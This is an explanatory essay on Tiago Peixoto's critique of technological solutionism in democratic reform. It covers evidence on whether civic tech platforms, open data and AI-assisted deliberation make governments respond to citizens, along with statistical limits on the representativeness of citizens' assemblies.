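# Tiago Peixoto's critique of technological solutionism in democratic reform

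## What does Peixoto mean by solutionism?

Tiago C. Peixoto is an international civil servant who studies how governments use digital technology to hear from citizens and how they respond. Peixoto led the World Bank's Digital Engagement Evaluation Team, according to a post on Peixoto's blog, Democracy Spot. CitizenLab's interview *Governments have no other option than involving citizens* lists work with the European Commission, the OECD and the Brazilian House of Representatives. Tech Policy Press's *Tiago C. Peixoto* also lists a visiting professorship at the University of Southampton's Centre for Democratic Futures.

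Much of this work concerns civic tech, the digital tools citizens use to report problems, petition, vote on budgets or comment on policy. Typical examples are FixMyStreet, a British website for reporting potholes and broken street lights to the local council, and online voting in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Uptake, the number of people who use a platform, is easy to count. Peixoto cares more about responsiveness, meaning identifiable action by a government or service provider as a result of what citizens said. A platform can have a million users and still not lead to any such action.

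### Where the word comes from

Solutionism means treating a political or social problem as one that the right technology can solve. Peixoto did not coin the term, which the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here: The Folly of Technological Solutionism*. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who interviewed Morozov that May, quotes the book's description of an ideology that recasts politics, public health, education and policing as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". Morozov told Schüll that he had been writing "silicon mentality" until, at a late stage, he found the word "solutionism" while reading about urban planning and architecture.

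Peixoto uses the term more narrowly than Morozov. Morozov objects partly to the choice of problems, because once sensors and smartphones are everywhere, inefficiency and ambiguity start to look like defects, and people try to fix things that may not need fixing. Peixoto thinks it is a real problem that governments often ignore their citizens, but disputes the belief that they do so because they lack a better channel for hearing from them.

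The term "solutionism" matters less than the argument behind it, which Peixoto was making by 2013 without using the term. He uses it in the Democracy Spot post *Unwritten 2025*, in response to a pitch to cure wealth inequality with blockchain-powered AI. He uses it again in *The Algorithmic Hand* (Peixoto, 2025), where he concedes that a paper proposing technical means may itself be solutionist.

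Peixoto also differs from Morozov in method. Powell (2013), in *Book review*, thought Morozov's critique was largely superficial. Morozov's book ends with a call for close empirical studies, but when Schüll asked whether Morozov would do any, the answer was that somebody else would have to. Peixoto's statistical work on participation platforms is not the ethnography Schüll had in mind, but it does test the general suspicion against data that could prove it wrong, at least in one domain.

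### The argument in four steps

Peixoto has made the argument in pieces, over more than a decade of talks and papers. Put in order, it goes like this.

Filling in a form on a phone takes a minute, while attending a public meeting takes an evening, so technology should lead more people to take part. Peixoto (2014), in *Friend or Foe*, the slides for a talk at the University of Westminster, gives lower transaction costs as the rationale for using technology in participation. Peixoto accepts this rationale with reservations. *Technology and Citizen Engagement* (Peixoto, 2014) reprints a summary of the talk written by Sonia Bussu of Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation. In Bussu's account, Peixoto observed that weighing costs against benefits cannot explain why people vote, since a single vote almost never decides an election. Peixoto also showed data on participatory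 budgeting in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, where online voting seemed to bring in new voters, but from the same richer and better-educated groups as before.

In Peixoto's view, citizens mostly lack an answer from government. *The Algorithmic Hand* calls this the "voice–responsiveness gap". To close it, a government must show how citizens' input changed what it did, including where the change was inconvenient. It is not enough to acknowledge the input politely, or to adopt the recommendations that suit an existing agenda and quietly drop the rest. In the Westminster talk, Peixoto reported that getting a government response on FixMyStreet made people 28 percent more likely to take part again, a smaller effect than most people would assume. People evidently have other reasons to report a pothole, so a steady flow of reports is poor evidence that the government is responding to them.

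Whether a government responds to citizens depends on rules, incentives and organised pressure. Officials need both the capacity to act on what citizens say and the willingness to do so, which depends on having a reason to act. Software can add to capacity, for instance by sending a complaint straight to the right desk, but it does much less for willingness. In their study of 23 platforms, Peixoto and Jonathan Fox also distinguish upwards accountability, in which front-line staff answer to their managers, from downwards accountability, in which government answers to the public. A dashboard of complaints strengthens upwards accountability by letting a manager see which repair crews are slow, but it gives residents no power over the manager. Downwards accountability usually requires an election, a binding vote or a campaign.

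A tool that only makes it easier for people to speak will therefore lead more people to speak but produce few results. *The Algorithmic Hand* calls this "more participation, same disregard". This conclusion does not apply to a tool introduced together with a new rule, such as one that binds a city to honour the result of a budget vote.

Peixoto's argument depends on the claim about rules, incentives and pressure, which is empirical. If governments neglected people mainly because they could not hear them, making it easier to speak up would be enough, and the solutionists would be right. Peixoto's 2014 slides list eight reasons why technology often fails in this field, including political will, a poor understanding of incentives, bad choices about who takes part and in what order, and a missing link between the tool and existing institutions. Only the last entry, on technical and graphic design,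 concerns how well the software was built, which suggests that Peixoto sees the main obstacles elsewhere. But the list is a practitioner's judgement rather than a finding, and the slides do not give the number of failures under each heading.

### A hope with a long history

Peixoto opens *The Algorithmic Hand* with a history of people expecting a new machine to renew democracy. The paper discusses citizens' assemblies, which are groups chosen by lot, usually balanced by age, sex and similar traits, that study an issue and make recommendations. It focuses on deliberation at scale, which means using technology, now mostly AI, to let thousands or more people reason together about policy. The title is Peixoto's name for AI that helps citizens act together on conclusions they have reached by deliberation. Such AI would lower coordination costs, which are the time, money and information that acting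 together requires. Peixoto includes the history as a warning about this proposal as well as others.

It begins with the optical telegraph of revolutionary France, a chain of towers that relayed coded signals by sight. Rousseau and others had thought democracy impossible in a large country because its citizens could not all gather in one place to deliberate, as the ancients had. Alexandre Vandermonde replied in a 1795 lecture, which Peixoto quotes in the Westminster slides, that Rousseau had not taken the telegraph into account. Vandermonde saw no reason why all French citizens could not communicate their will in a rather short time.

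In 1919, the *San Francisco Chronicle* expected the telephone to revive the participatory spirit of ancient Athens. Advocates of "teledemocracy" had similar hopes for cable television in the 1980s. In the 1990s, Al Gore predicted that the Information Superhighway would bring a "new Athenian Age", and by the 2010s reformers expected open data and civic tech to bring transparency, participation and accountable government.

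To explain why hopes for technology in democracy keep returning, Peixoto borrows a phrase from the sociologist Armand Mattelart, who blamed a "strange alchemy of cynicism, naïveté, and amnesia". Peixoto does not elaborate on the phrase. The history best supports amnesia, since the telephone and the internet were each supposed to bring a new Athens, some seventy years apart. Cynicism presumably refers to people who find the promise useful without believing it, but Peixoto names nobody. Peixoto adds that in each wave the enthusiasts treated technology as a way to increase participation and paid little attention to the structures of power that determine whether participation has any effect.

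A list of disappointed hopes is limited evidence. It shows that people overpromise, but it doesn't measure what the telephone or cable television did to democracy, and someone could probably compile a similar list of hopes that came partly true. Showing the mechanism at work requires a case in which someone traces the steps from the technology to the official, and Peixoto supplied one in 2013.

### Open data, link by link

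Open data here means government records published in formats that computers can read and anyone may reuse. Around 2010, many reformers treated it as nearly the same thing as open government. Yu and Robinson (2012), in *The New Ambiguity of Open Government*, objected that the phrase "open government" had come to cover both the politics of public accountability and the technology for sharing files. A government could therefore publish harmless data in excellent formats and take credit for being accountable. Yu and Robinson proposed keeping the politics and the technology separate.

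Peixoto (2013), in *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, a reply in the *UCLA Law Review Discourse*, agrees and then goes further. Yu and Robinson, Peixoto argues, use transparency and accountability almost interchangeably. A government can be transparent all by itself, by disclosing things that nobody reads. Accountability takes two parties, because somebody has to hold somebody else to account. At a minimum, four things must happen:

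1. The government discloses the information.
2. The information reaches the public it concerns.
3. Members of that public can make sense of it and react.
4. Officials respond to the reaction, or the public sanctions them through institutions.

Disclosure, Peixoto notes, is at most a quarter of this.

Suppose a ministry publishes all its school-building contracts in a large spreadsheet. Few parents will open it, so someone with the technical skill must turn it into a map or a ranking of contractors. Peixoto calls such people "techno-mediators". Then a newspaper or broadcaster must report the story, which requires a free press. Peixoto groups these requirements as the *publicity condition*, an idea he takes from the political scientists Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin. Without a free press, the information will seldom reach the public by other routes, because governments that censor newspapers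 tend to restrict the internet and civic groups too.

Suppose the story runs, and parents learn that the minister's cousin built the school with the leaking roof. They still need a way to act on what they know. This is the *political agency condition*, which requires at least free and regular elections, and preferably ways to take part in decisions between elections, such as participatory budgeting or citizen juries. Peixoto does not see hackathons, weekend events where programmers build things with public data, as a substitute, because they use the skills of a few technologists and leave most people's knowledge out of the decision. If nobody can punish or reward the minister, even good data will not lead to accountability.

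Peixoto cites much of the evidence in his footnotes. In Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that publicising audits of local corruption affected how incumbents did at the polls, so disclosure can lead to accountability. In a Kenyan field experiment by Kelly Zhang, villagers responded to information about local spending only when it came with guidance on how to take part in local decisions. In Mexico, Alberto Chong and colleagues found that voters who learned of corruption might respond by not voting. In Vietnam, a one-party state, transparency made National Assembly delegates answer to the party. An experiment by Edmund Malesky and colleagues found that the more publicity a delegate's conduct received, the less critical of the government the delegate became, and that exposed delegates who did not conform were the most likely to lose their seats.

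Peixoto's own data work in the article is modest. He looked up how Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, had scored the 37 countries with national open data sites. It rated the press free in 57 percent of them, partly free in 24 percent and not free in 19 percent. For political rights and civil liberties, the figures were 70, 16 and 14 percent. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all had open data sites and were rated not free on both measures.

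These figures describe only the two conditions. Peixoto did not check whether any official in the 37 countries was held accountable because of a dataset, or which datasets were politically sensitive. The article closes by inferring that open data's potential for accountability is proportional to how far the two conditions hold, and Peixoto labels this a hypothesis. Peixoto also cautions that while the governments of the unfree countries may be posing as open, reformers inside them may be using a fashionable policy to push for more. Outsiders who dismiss the policy as manipulation could undercut those reformers.

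Years later, in Democracy Spot's *Easter readings*, Peixoto returned to the subject after a review of a decade of research on open government found little empirical evidence about its effects. Peixoto partly blamed early advocates who had pursued transparency without asking when it works. That seems fair, though the lack of evidence doesn't show that open government had no effects.

### What Peixoto does not claim

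Peixoto does not say that technology is useless. In the Democracy Spot post *The haves and the have-nots*, Peixoto, Jonathan Mellon and Fredrik Sjoberg write that civic tech seems "not inherently good nor bad" for democratic institutions. Its effect depends on who takes part and on the choices of platform designers and governments.

One of Peixoto's favourites is NOSSAS, a Brazilian organisation that uses online campaigns to draw people into offline action, such as turning up at legislative votes. It puts pressure on prosecutors and legislators as well as the mayor or governor. Anyone can start a campaign on its platform, Pressure Pan, but Peixoto reports on Democracy Spot that campaigns which also get direct support from NOSSAS are three times more likely to succeed. This fits his argument, since the software is the same and the organising differs. But NOSSAS may pick campaigns that were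 going to win anyway, which would weaken the evidence. Peixoto also discloses that he sat on its board.

Peixoto also does not think that a technology's effects are fixed in advance. In *Citizen Engagement* (2019), a World Bank report, he and the technologist Tom Steinberg ask whether digital technologies will change how citizens engage and how people seek, use and contest power. Development specialists often say that poorer countries can "leapfrog", or skip a stage that richer ones went through, as many did by adopting mobile phones without laying landlines. Peixoto and Steinberg think something similar could happen with citizen engagement, because newer states have less rigid institutions and fewer old systems to work around. But they think this flexibility could also lead to worse outcomes. Countries "can leapfrog to worse futures, not only better ones", they write in the World Bank's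 *2020 and Beyond*, their summary of the report. They expect none of the good scenarios to come about without deliberate action, and they list six measures for governments to take.

The report makes eleven predictions, which Peixoto and Steinberg drew from interviews with about thirty scholars and practitioners. In Apolitical's *11 predictions about tech and citizen engagement*, they say they have no doubt that some will turn out "laughably wrong".

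## When do digital platforms get governments to act, and who benefits?

Peixoto's argument about open data concerned information that governments release. Peixoto and Jonathan Fox of American University then studied platforms that carry complaints and demands to governments, and asked how often officials act on what they receive.

In *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?* (2016), Peixoto and Fox reviewed the evidence on 23 information and communication technology (ICT) platforms, including the international petition site Change.org, in 17 countries. Earlier research had mostly measured uptake, which they call "yelp", rather than government response, which they call "teeth".

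Peixoto and Fox rated government response as high if officials acted on at least half of what citizens sent in, medium if they acted on 20 to 50 percent, and low if they acted on less than 20 percent. Where no such percentage existed, they compared conditions before and after with the project's goals. Their table of evidence lists seven platforms as high, four as medium, and twelve as low or none, although their text counts only three as medium.

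| Response | Platform | Led by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Proactive Listening, Dominican Republic | Government | Corruption reports down 70% |
| High | MajiVoice, Kenya | Government | Response time halved |
| High | Rio 1746, Brazil | Government | 99% of complaints reported solved |
| High | Rio Grande do Sul budget vote, Brazil | Government | All prioritised projects entered in the budget |
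| High | Lungisa, South Africa | Civil society | 98% of complaints reported solved |
| High | I Change My City, India | Civil society | 51% of complaints resolved |
| High | Por Mi Barrio, Uruguay | Civil society | 50% of complaints resolved |
| Medium | Maji Matone, Tanzania | Civil society | Action on 40% of reports |
| Medium | Change.org, international | Civil society | 25% chance of a response per signature |
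| Medium | Pressure Pan, Brazil | Civil society | 24% of supported campaigns succeeded |
| Medium | Punjab feedback system, Pakistan | Government | About 6,000 administrative actions |
| Low | Check My School, Philippines | Civil society | 11% response rate |
| Low | LAPOR, Indonesia | Government | 8% of reports got a response |
| Low | Chemi Kucha, Georgia | Civil society | 4% of reports fixed |
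| Low | MyVoice, Nigeria | Donor | 6 replies to 314 messages |
| Low | I Paid a Bribe, India | Civil society | "Very limited", according to staff |
| Low | U-Report, Uganda | Donor | Anecdotes only |
| None | Huduma, Kenya | Civil society | 0 of 3,000 reports resolved |
| Low or none | IMCO, Mexico; Sauti Za Wananchi, Tanzania | Civil society | No documented response |
| Low | Karnataka feedback system, India; e-Chautari, Nepal; Barrios Digital, Bolivia | Donor | No documented response |

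The gap between Lungisa and Huduma is too wide to be an artefact of measurement, but the figures in the middle of the table are less reliable. Mellon, Gilman and colleagues (2017), in *Gender and Political Mobilization Online*, found that only 1.2 percent of petitions on Change.org succeeded. The table's 25 percent is the chance that an average signature leads to a response, which is much higher because signatures are concentrated on the few petitions that win. Change.org would rate low if the table measured success by petition.

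Pressure Pan's 24 percent success rate has a similar problem, because it covers only the campaigns that got direct help from NOSSAS. Those campaigns were three times as likely to succeed as the rest, so the rest presumably succeed about 8 percent of the time, which would also rate low. In Punjab, 6,000 actions is not many for a system that had contacted nearly a million citizens, though most of them may have had nothing to complain about.

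Peixoto and Fox acknowledge that the high ratings depend heavily on the platforms' own reports. They took the figures for Lungisa, Rio 1746 and I Change My City from the platforms' websites on a single day in March 2015. Rio 1746 reported 99 percent of complaints solved but only 74 percent of users satisfied, so some complaints were probably marked as solved when the problem remained. Peixoto and Fox also left out platforms with too little evidence to rate, and they do not claim the sample is representative. If well-run projects are more likely to keep records, the true share of responsive platforms is lower than seven in 23.

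### What the seven had in common

Governments ran four of the seven high-response platforms and were partners in the other three. Six of the seven combined the software with offline action, such as staff following up with the responsible agency or residents monitoring how the money was spent. Five published what citizens had reported.

These figures mean little without a comparison with the other sixteen platforms. Government leadership still seems to matter in that comparison, since four of the six government-led platforms rated high, against three of the twelve led by civil society groups. None of the five donor-led platforms reached a medium rating. Offline action also looks promising, since only half of the other sixteen platforms had it.

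Five of the seven more responsive platforms published the feedback, a slightly lower share than the 18 out of 23 across all platforms. Peixoto and Fox nevertheless cite the five as a sign that downwards accountability goes with greater responsiveness. Earlier in the same paper, they report no pattern between disclosure and response, which seems the better reading of their data.

None of the factors guarantees a response. Indonesia's government ran LAPOR, but only 8 percent of reports got an answer. I Paid a Bribe and Check My School had government partners, and e-Chautari and Barrios Digital had offline action. Peixoto and Fox conclude that there is no "magic bullet", and that success requires several factors that reinforce one another.

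Platforms with similar technology have had very different results. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, note that developers copied Britain's FixMyStreet in Georgia and that it inspired I Change My City in India. Users or councils marked about 40 percent of the British reports as fixed. The Indian site resolved 51 percent, and the Georgian one, Chemi Kucha, fixed 4 percent within a year of activity. The periods and definitions differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the shared idea of mapping potholes is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

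### Three platforms in Uganda and Kenya

U-Report is a text-message service that UNICEF set up in Uganda to poll young people every week about issues such as child marriage and access to schooling. It had more than 299,000 registered users. UNICEF published the results in newspapers and on radio and television, and gave members of parliament direct access to the system. Judged by uptake, the usual measure, U-Report was a great success, and UNICEF was extending it to Rwanda, Nigeria, Mexico and other countries.

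A detailed evaluation cited by Peixoto and Fox found no systematic evidence that U-Report affected policy or the behaviour of members of parliament. In their slides *The haves and the have nots*, Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg report preliminary results from a related project, in which four of 27 members said U-Report had influenced their decisions or actions in some way. Its users were also not typical of Ugandan youth, since 47 percent had some university education and a quarter worked for the government.

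MajiVoice, a system for handling complaints about water in Kenyan cities, halved response times, and 60 percent of surveyed customers were satisfied. Three-quarters of the complaints were made in person and 21 percent by telephone, while less than 3 percent came by text message or online. The technology was useful in the back office, where it attached each complaint to a work order that managers could track. Peixoto and Fox also credit the government's contracts with water providers, which could be renewed only if the providers performed well, and a regulator that could start legal action when a provider missed its standards.

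Huduma, also in Kenya, was closer to the usual idea of "civic tech". Citizens sent in about 3,000 reports of problems by text message, email or Twitter. An assessment found that none had been resolved. Huduma's reporting channels were arguably more modern than MajiVoice's, but it had no comparable system for handling the reports.

### Capacity and willingness

Peixoto and Fox's main conclusion from cases like these is that platforms have increased officials' capacity to respond but, with a few exceptions, have not affected their willingness. Knowing where leaks are helps a manager who already wants to fix them. The Dominican electricity company in the table telephones a random sample of customers after handling their complaints, and uses their answers to decide on disciplinary action and bonuses. This is upwards accountability, which works because someone senior cares how complaints are handled.

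Governments whose leaders are willing to act may still lack the capacity to do so. In Punjab, senior officials had the government contact citizens directly about bribery and the quality of services. But front-line staff often entered fake or incorrect phone numbers for the people they had served, and civil service rules limited how far managers could punish staff.

Peixoto and Fox inferred their conclusion about officials' willingness from the case histories. They coded eleven characteristics of each platform, including who led it, how many people used it and whether it published responses, but did not measure how willing officials were before or after it arrived. A platform could have changed some officials' minds without the study detecting it.

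Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments that already intend to act are probably more likely to build a platform or join one built by a civil society group. Government involvement would then be associated with a high response rate even if the platform contributed nothing. This weakens any advice to "get the government on board", because a reluctant government remains reluctant after signing a partnership agreement. It is less of a problem for Peixoto's broader argument that the motive to respond comes from somewhere other than the software. To separate the platform's effect from the government's existing willingness to act, researchers would need to follow the same agencies before and after a platform arrived, ideally alongside similar agencies that did not get one.

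Chen's later study, *When does digital democracy work?*, used 262 petitions on a single well-known Taiwanese site, along with interviews and meeting records, to relate the government's response to the policy domain. Petitioners on one site face the same software and the same national government, so differences in response between domains must come from something else. That supports Peixoto and Fox, but their term "willingness" may be too coarse if a government is willing on one subject and unwilling on another. Six of the seven high-response platforms in their own study handled individual complaints, mostly about services, which are easier to satisfy than a demand to change a policy.

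In the Democracy Technologies interview *Rethinking the link between digital divide and unequal participation outcomes*, Peixoto told governments, "if you're not willing to respond, don't do it." Consultations are now easy to launch, and each one held by a government unwilling to respond can widen the gap between citizen voice and government responsiveness.

### Does a response bring people back?

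Some practitioners treat sustained uptake as a sign of responsiveness, because citizens would presumably stop using a platform that never got them anything. Sjoberg and colleagues tested the connection with 399,364 reports that 154,957 people had submitted to FixMyStreet from 2007 onwards. They start from a simple model of the decision to take part:

R = P × B − C

People take part when the benefit they would get if it has an effect, multiplied by the probability that it does, outweighs the time and effort required. A website reduces that time and effort. The probability depends largely on the council, and users should revise their estimate of it after seeing what happens to their first report.

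Sjoberg and colleagues excluded users who marked their own reports as fixed, because people who return to the site to do this are already keen users, and including them would make the comparison misleading. They compared people whose first report someone else had marked as fixed within 35 days with people whose first report nobody had marked as fixed by then, and checked who sent another report between day 35 and the end of the year. Their model controlled for the local council, the date, the type of problem and whether the user had attached a photograph.

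They estimate that 18.2 percent of users report again after a fix, compared with 11.6 percent without one. That is a 57 percent increase, about twice the 28 percent Peixoto gave in the 2014 Westminster talk, but a difference of only 6.6 percentage points. Most users did not report again even after a fix, perhaps because they had nothing else to report.

Sjoberg and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation. They could not check whether problems marked as fixed had actually been fixed. They describe the effect on the total number of later reports as small, but the coefficients they print do not obviously support this.

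Users' opinions are not a much better guide to responsiveness than their return visits. *Who Benefits From Civic Technology?* (2015), a survey by mySociety, the charity that runs FixMyStreet, found that over 85 percent of civic tech users in each country believed the sites helped them hold government to account. The survey covered different platforms from the 23 above, but if users' confidence closely followed actual response rates, it would probably be lower.

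### Who benefits when participation is unequal?

Users of civic tech are often better educated than their neighbours, and critics tend to assume that these users get most of the benefits. Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg (2022) tested this in *The Haves and the Have Nots* by combining eight earlier studies. For four platforms, they traced inequality from internet access to participation, then to participants' demands, and finally to what the government did. On every platform, they found a stage at which inequality did not carry over to the next. The reasons were quite different, and some are more reassuring than others.

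Iceland's attempt in 2011 to write a constitution with online suggestions from the public is the least reassuring case. Participation was skewed towards the privileged, but Peixoto told Democracy Technologies that the evidence showed it had no impact on decisions, because of the surrounding politics. *Digital Tools and the Derailment of Iceland's New Constitution* concludes more cautiously that nobody can establish a causal link between the digital input and the content or fate of the bill. If Peixoto is right, neither the privileged nor anyone else gained an advantage by taking part.

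On FixMyStreet, some of the inequality in who used the platform carried over to who got repairs. The project's earlier slides describe users as older, better educated and more often male than the population. Their reports were less skewed, though better-educated areas still sent in more of them. Councils were about as likely to fix a reported problem in one kind of area as in another, so areas that reported more also got more repairs. In the interview, Peixoto said that reports signed with a man's name were more likely to get a response than those signed with a woman's, other things being equal.

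Women, the disadvantaged group, appear to have more success than men on Change.org. Mellon and colleagues inferred the sex of 3.9 million signers in 132 countries from their first names. Men created 56 percent of petitions, but women created 51.8 percent of the successful ones. Women's petitions drew an average of 432 signatures, compared with 273 for men's, and the difference in success was no longer statistically significant after accounting for signatures. The researchers argue that because only about one in eighty petitions succeeds, signers influence the outcome more than creators do, and women made up 57 percent of users in the sample.

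Petitioners declared their own victories, but the researchers checked 296 of them and found 81 percent confirmed or highly plausible. A bigger problem is deciding who counts as a participant. If participants are the signers, most were women and the results leaned towards the issues women favoured, as the usual assumption predicts. The earlier slides classed Change.org as the only platform that followed the assumed route. Good Authority, a political science site, cautions that the result may also stem from this platform's design, and that only comparisons with other platforms can settle the question.

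The participatory budgeting vote in Rio Grande do Sul is the best example of how institutional design can affect who benefits. In *Effects of the Internet on Participation*, Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016) found that online voting raised turnout there by 8.2 percent. The new voters could have shifted money towards richer places, but two rules limited their influence. Public meetings drew up the list of projects before online voting began, and a formula known as the distributive matrix, which voters could not change, steered spending towards poorer areas.

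*Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* compares the official online and offline results from 2014, when about 256,000 of 1.3 million voters voted online, to see whether the two groups chose different projects. People with a postgraduate degree were 39 percentage points more likely to vote online than people with no formal education. But across 440 proposals, a proposal's share of the offline vote accounted for 84 percent of the variation in its share of the online vote, and online voters were no less favourable than offline voters to the 44 projects that clearly redistributed money.

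In the interview, Peixoto credits the design of the process for such results. The voting study considers that explanation but finds it more plausible that most voters knew very little about the projects. Projects nearer the top of the ballot, or with longer descriptions, got more votes. Moving from first place to twentieth reduced a project's support by about 1.5 percentage points, a large drop when the average project received around 6 percent. If rich and poor voters were both partly guessing, their agreement is weak evidence of what they wanted, and it might disappear in a well-publicised vote. The formula would still protect poorer areas, at least on paper. The earlier slides contain no direct data on whether the winning projects were built.

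## Why does Peixoto doubt that AI will transform democracy?

Peixoto mostly accepts that AI might let thousands of people deliberate in a citizens' assembly instead of a hundred, but doubts whether governments would act on the result. Assemblies are hard to enlarge because facilitated discussion works best in groups of about 6 to 12 people, so every extra hundred participants needs about ten more facilitators, and somebody has to combine the groups' conclusions. Many reformers hope that AI can do this work.

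### What AI can already do

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* reviews 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the uses of AI into nine types, including translation, transcription, facilitation and "sense-making" (grouping and summarising large numbers of comments). When Cambridge, England, consulted residents on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods in 2024, council staff estimated that AI halved the time needed to analyse written comments. The European Commission used machine translation to let people contribute to its Conference on the Future of Europe in 24 languages.

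AI can also mediate. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which drafts many possible statements for a group, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks a winner by simulating an election. The OECD credits it with improving clarity, fairness and consensus in a British study with 5,734 participants. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests it could in principle serve very large groups.

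Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, tested deliberation without a human moderator. In 2021, a nationally representative sample of 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy by video in 104 small groups. Software managed the speaking queue, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet members and intervened when someone was uncivil. It also polled group members on whether they had covered the arguments for and against a proposal. A control group of 661 people answered essentially the same questions without deliberating.

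The deliberators changed their views significantly on 66 of the 72 questions. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, the change was significant compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more, while Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. The effect seemed to last. Before the 2022 midterm elections, among people who called climate their most important issue, those who had deliberated were 10 percent more likely to support Democratic control of Congress.

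The experiment compared deliberating with not deliberating, so it can't show whether software moderates better than a person, although participants rated the platform at least as highly as projects with human moderators. It also measured opinions and voting preferences, not government action. Still, the voting result matters for Peixoto's argument, because politicians have a reason to respond to people who will vote on an issue. Fewer than a thousand people deliberated in the experiment, but if the same thing happened among millions, deliberation could make officials more willing to act even without any new rule.

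The OECD lists uses for AI but concludes that it cannot reconnect participation with decisions, and explicitly rejects a "techno-solutionist approach". In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. DemocracyNext's *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation with and beyond AI* likewise argues that scaling deliberation needs social and political change as well as technology. Peixoto's scepticism about a purely technical fix is therefore fairly common among people who work on these tools.

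### What problem would scale solve?

In *The Algorithmic Hand*, published in November 2025, Peixoto complains that proposals for deliberation at scale rarely explain what the scale is for. Peixoto supplies seven possible benefits:

1. More people would learn about policy and practise weighing other people's reasons.
2. More people would hear opposing arguments, which might reduce polarisation.
3. More people could take part, whereas a small assembly excludes almost everyone.
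4. A larger sample could reflect the population more accurately.
5. More participants would bring more knowledge, especially local knowledge that experts lack.
6. More people might accept the outcome as legitimate.
7. Governments might find the outcome harder to ignore.

The experiment by Fishkin and colleagues is mostly relevant to the second benefit. Peixoto cares most about the seventh, responsiveness, and calls it "the condition that determines whether any of the others matter". That seems too strong. Someone who learns to understand a political opponent gains something even if the government ignores them both, and Peixoto concedes that such benefits can have value on their own. His claim is more convincing for people who took part because they expected to influence a decision.

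Legitimacy also depends on what happens after deliberation. Ireland's 99-member citizens' assembly helped prepare the referendum that overturned the country's abortion ban. Peixoto points out that the assembly set the agenda, but its recommendations gained political force only when the wider public voted for them.

### Would a larger assembly be more representative?

Simple statistics can test the fourth benefit. For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is at most about

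1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

This gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for an assembly of 99 and about 3 for one of 1,000. If 55 percent of a country favours a proposal, a random group of 99 would still have a majority against it about one time in six, compared with less than one time in a thousand for a random group of 1,000. Most assemblies are small. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports a median of 40 participants in an OECD database of assemblies and similar bodies.

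The calculation assumes that everyone who receives an invitation accepts it. In the 343 cases with usable figures, the median acceptance rate was 4 percent. Suppose that a country is evenly divided, and that 6 percent of the proposal's supporters accept an invitation but only 4 percent of its opponents do. Supporters will make up 60 percent of the volunteers. An assembly of 1,000 drawn from those volunteers will be close to 60 percent supporters, with a small margin of error, even though supporters are only half the country.

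Organisers can partly correct for this by balancing the group, but they cannot balance it on traits they do not observe, which might include a dislike of meetings or a belief that politics is useless. Balancing on many traits at once also takes many people. Four traits with five categories each, plus two sexes, make 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so an assembly would need 1,250 members to include one person of each kind.

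Spada and Peixoto think AI might make larger assemblies easier to run, but say that it cannot yet stop people from refusing to come. They add that members influence one another during discussion, so two assemblies that both started out representative could reach different conclusions. Organisers would need to run several independent assemblies and average the results, which Spada and Peixoto believe nobody has done. Averaging might work only for fairly simple questions, because assemblies that write their own proposals will not produce the same list of options.

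Kyle Redman, who designs and runs such assemblies, objected to an earlier version of this argument in *How representative is it really?*, a 2023 exchange with Spada and Peixoto. His assemblies adopt a recommendation only if at least 80 percent of members support it, so an unlucky draw would rarely turn a minority view in the country into a recommendation. Spada and Peixoto answered that the group's composition affects what people come to think during the discussion. If the people who would have made the best case for option B stayed at home, nearly everyone else may settle on option A. The threshold therefore protects against chance errors in the final vote, but not against a missing point of view. It also makes ambitious proposals harder to pass.

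Redman also suggested raising acceptance rates by paying people properly and showing them that assemblies have an effect. A proposed Australian assembly on housing would pay members 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings. Redman also cited Ireland, where assemblies have a record of influence and, he said, acceptance rates exceed 10 percent. The later article reports rates of 10 and 7.5 percent for two Irish assemblies, and 44 percent for one in Georgia, a country with almost no experience of them. Organisers calculate these rates in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that a record of influence is enough to raise acceptance rates.

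By the end of the exchange, Redman called assemblies "broadly representative – just not statistically representative", which is close to Peixoto's position. The distinction could still matter politically. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a survey experiment with 1,308 people. Involving an assembly made a decision seem more legitimate, but even a minor bias in its membership substantially reduced the gain, and a larger bias could remove it.

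Peixoto is more hopeful about scale in *The Algorithmic Hand* than in his article with Spada, writing that it "may be the only viable path" to deliberation that is both inclusive and statistically representative. But a larger sample does not reduce the bias caused by people refusing to take part, so scale can at best be one of several things that such deliberation needs.

### Agreement without action

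Peixoto argues that scale can make governments more responsive because the more people a government ignores, the worse the consequences should be for it, other things being equal. *The Algorithmic Hand* presents this as reasoning rather than a finding, and U-Report in Uganda gives some grounds for doubt, since it had high uptake but no clear effect on policy. Large numbers probably matter only if people can use them to apply pressure, which is why Peixoto wants AI to help citizens organise as well as talk.

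Peixoto uses two American policies to show that agreement is not enough. Universal background checks for gun buyers and the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, both have broad support across the political spectrum, yet Peixoto describes action on them as stalled. If an AI-assisted assembly reached a consensus in favour of background checks, Congress would learn little it did not already know.

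Medicaid is the weaker example, because most states have expanded it, several after voters approved expansion through ballot measures. But those ballot measures support Peixoto's wider argument about rules, because a vote with legal force can change policy where years of favourable opinion polls have not.

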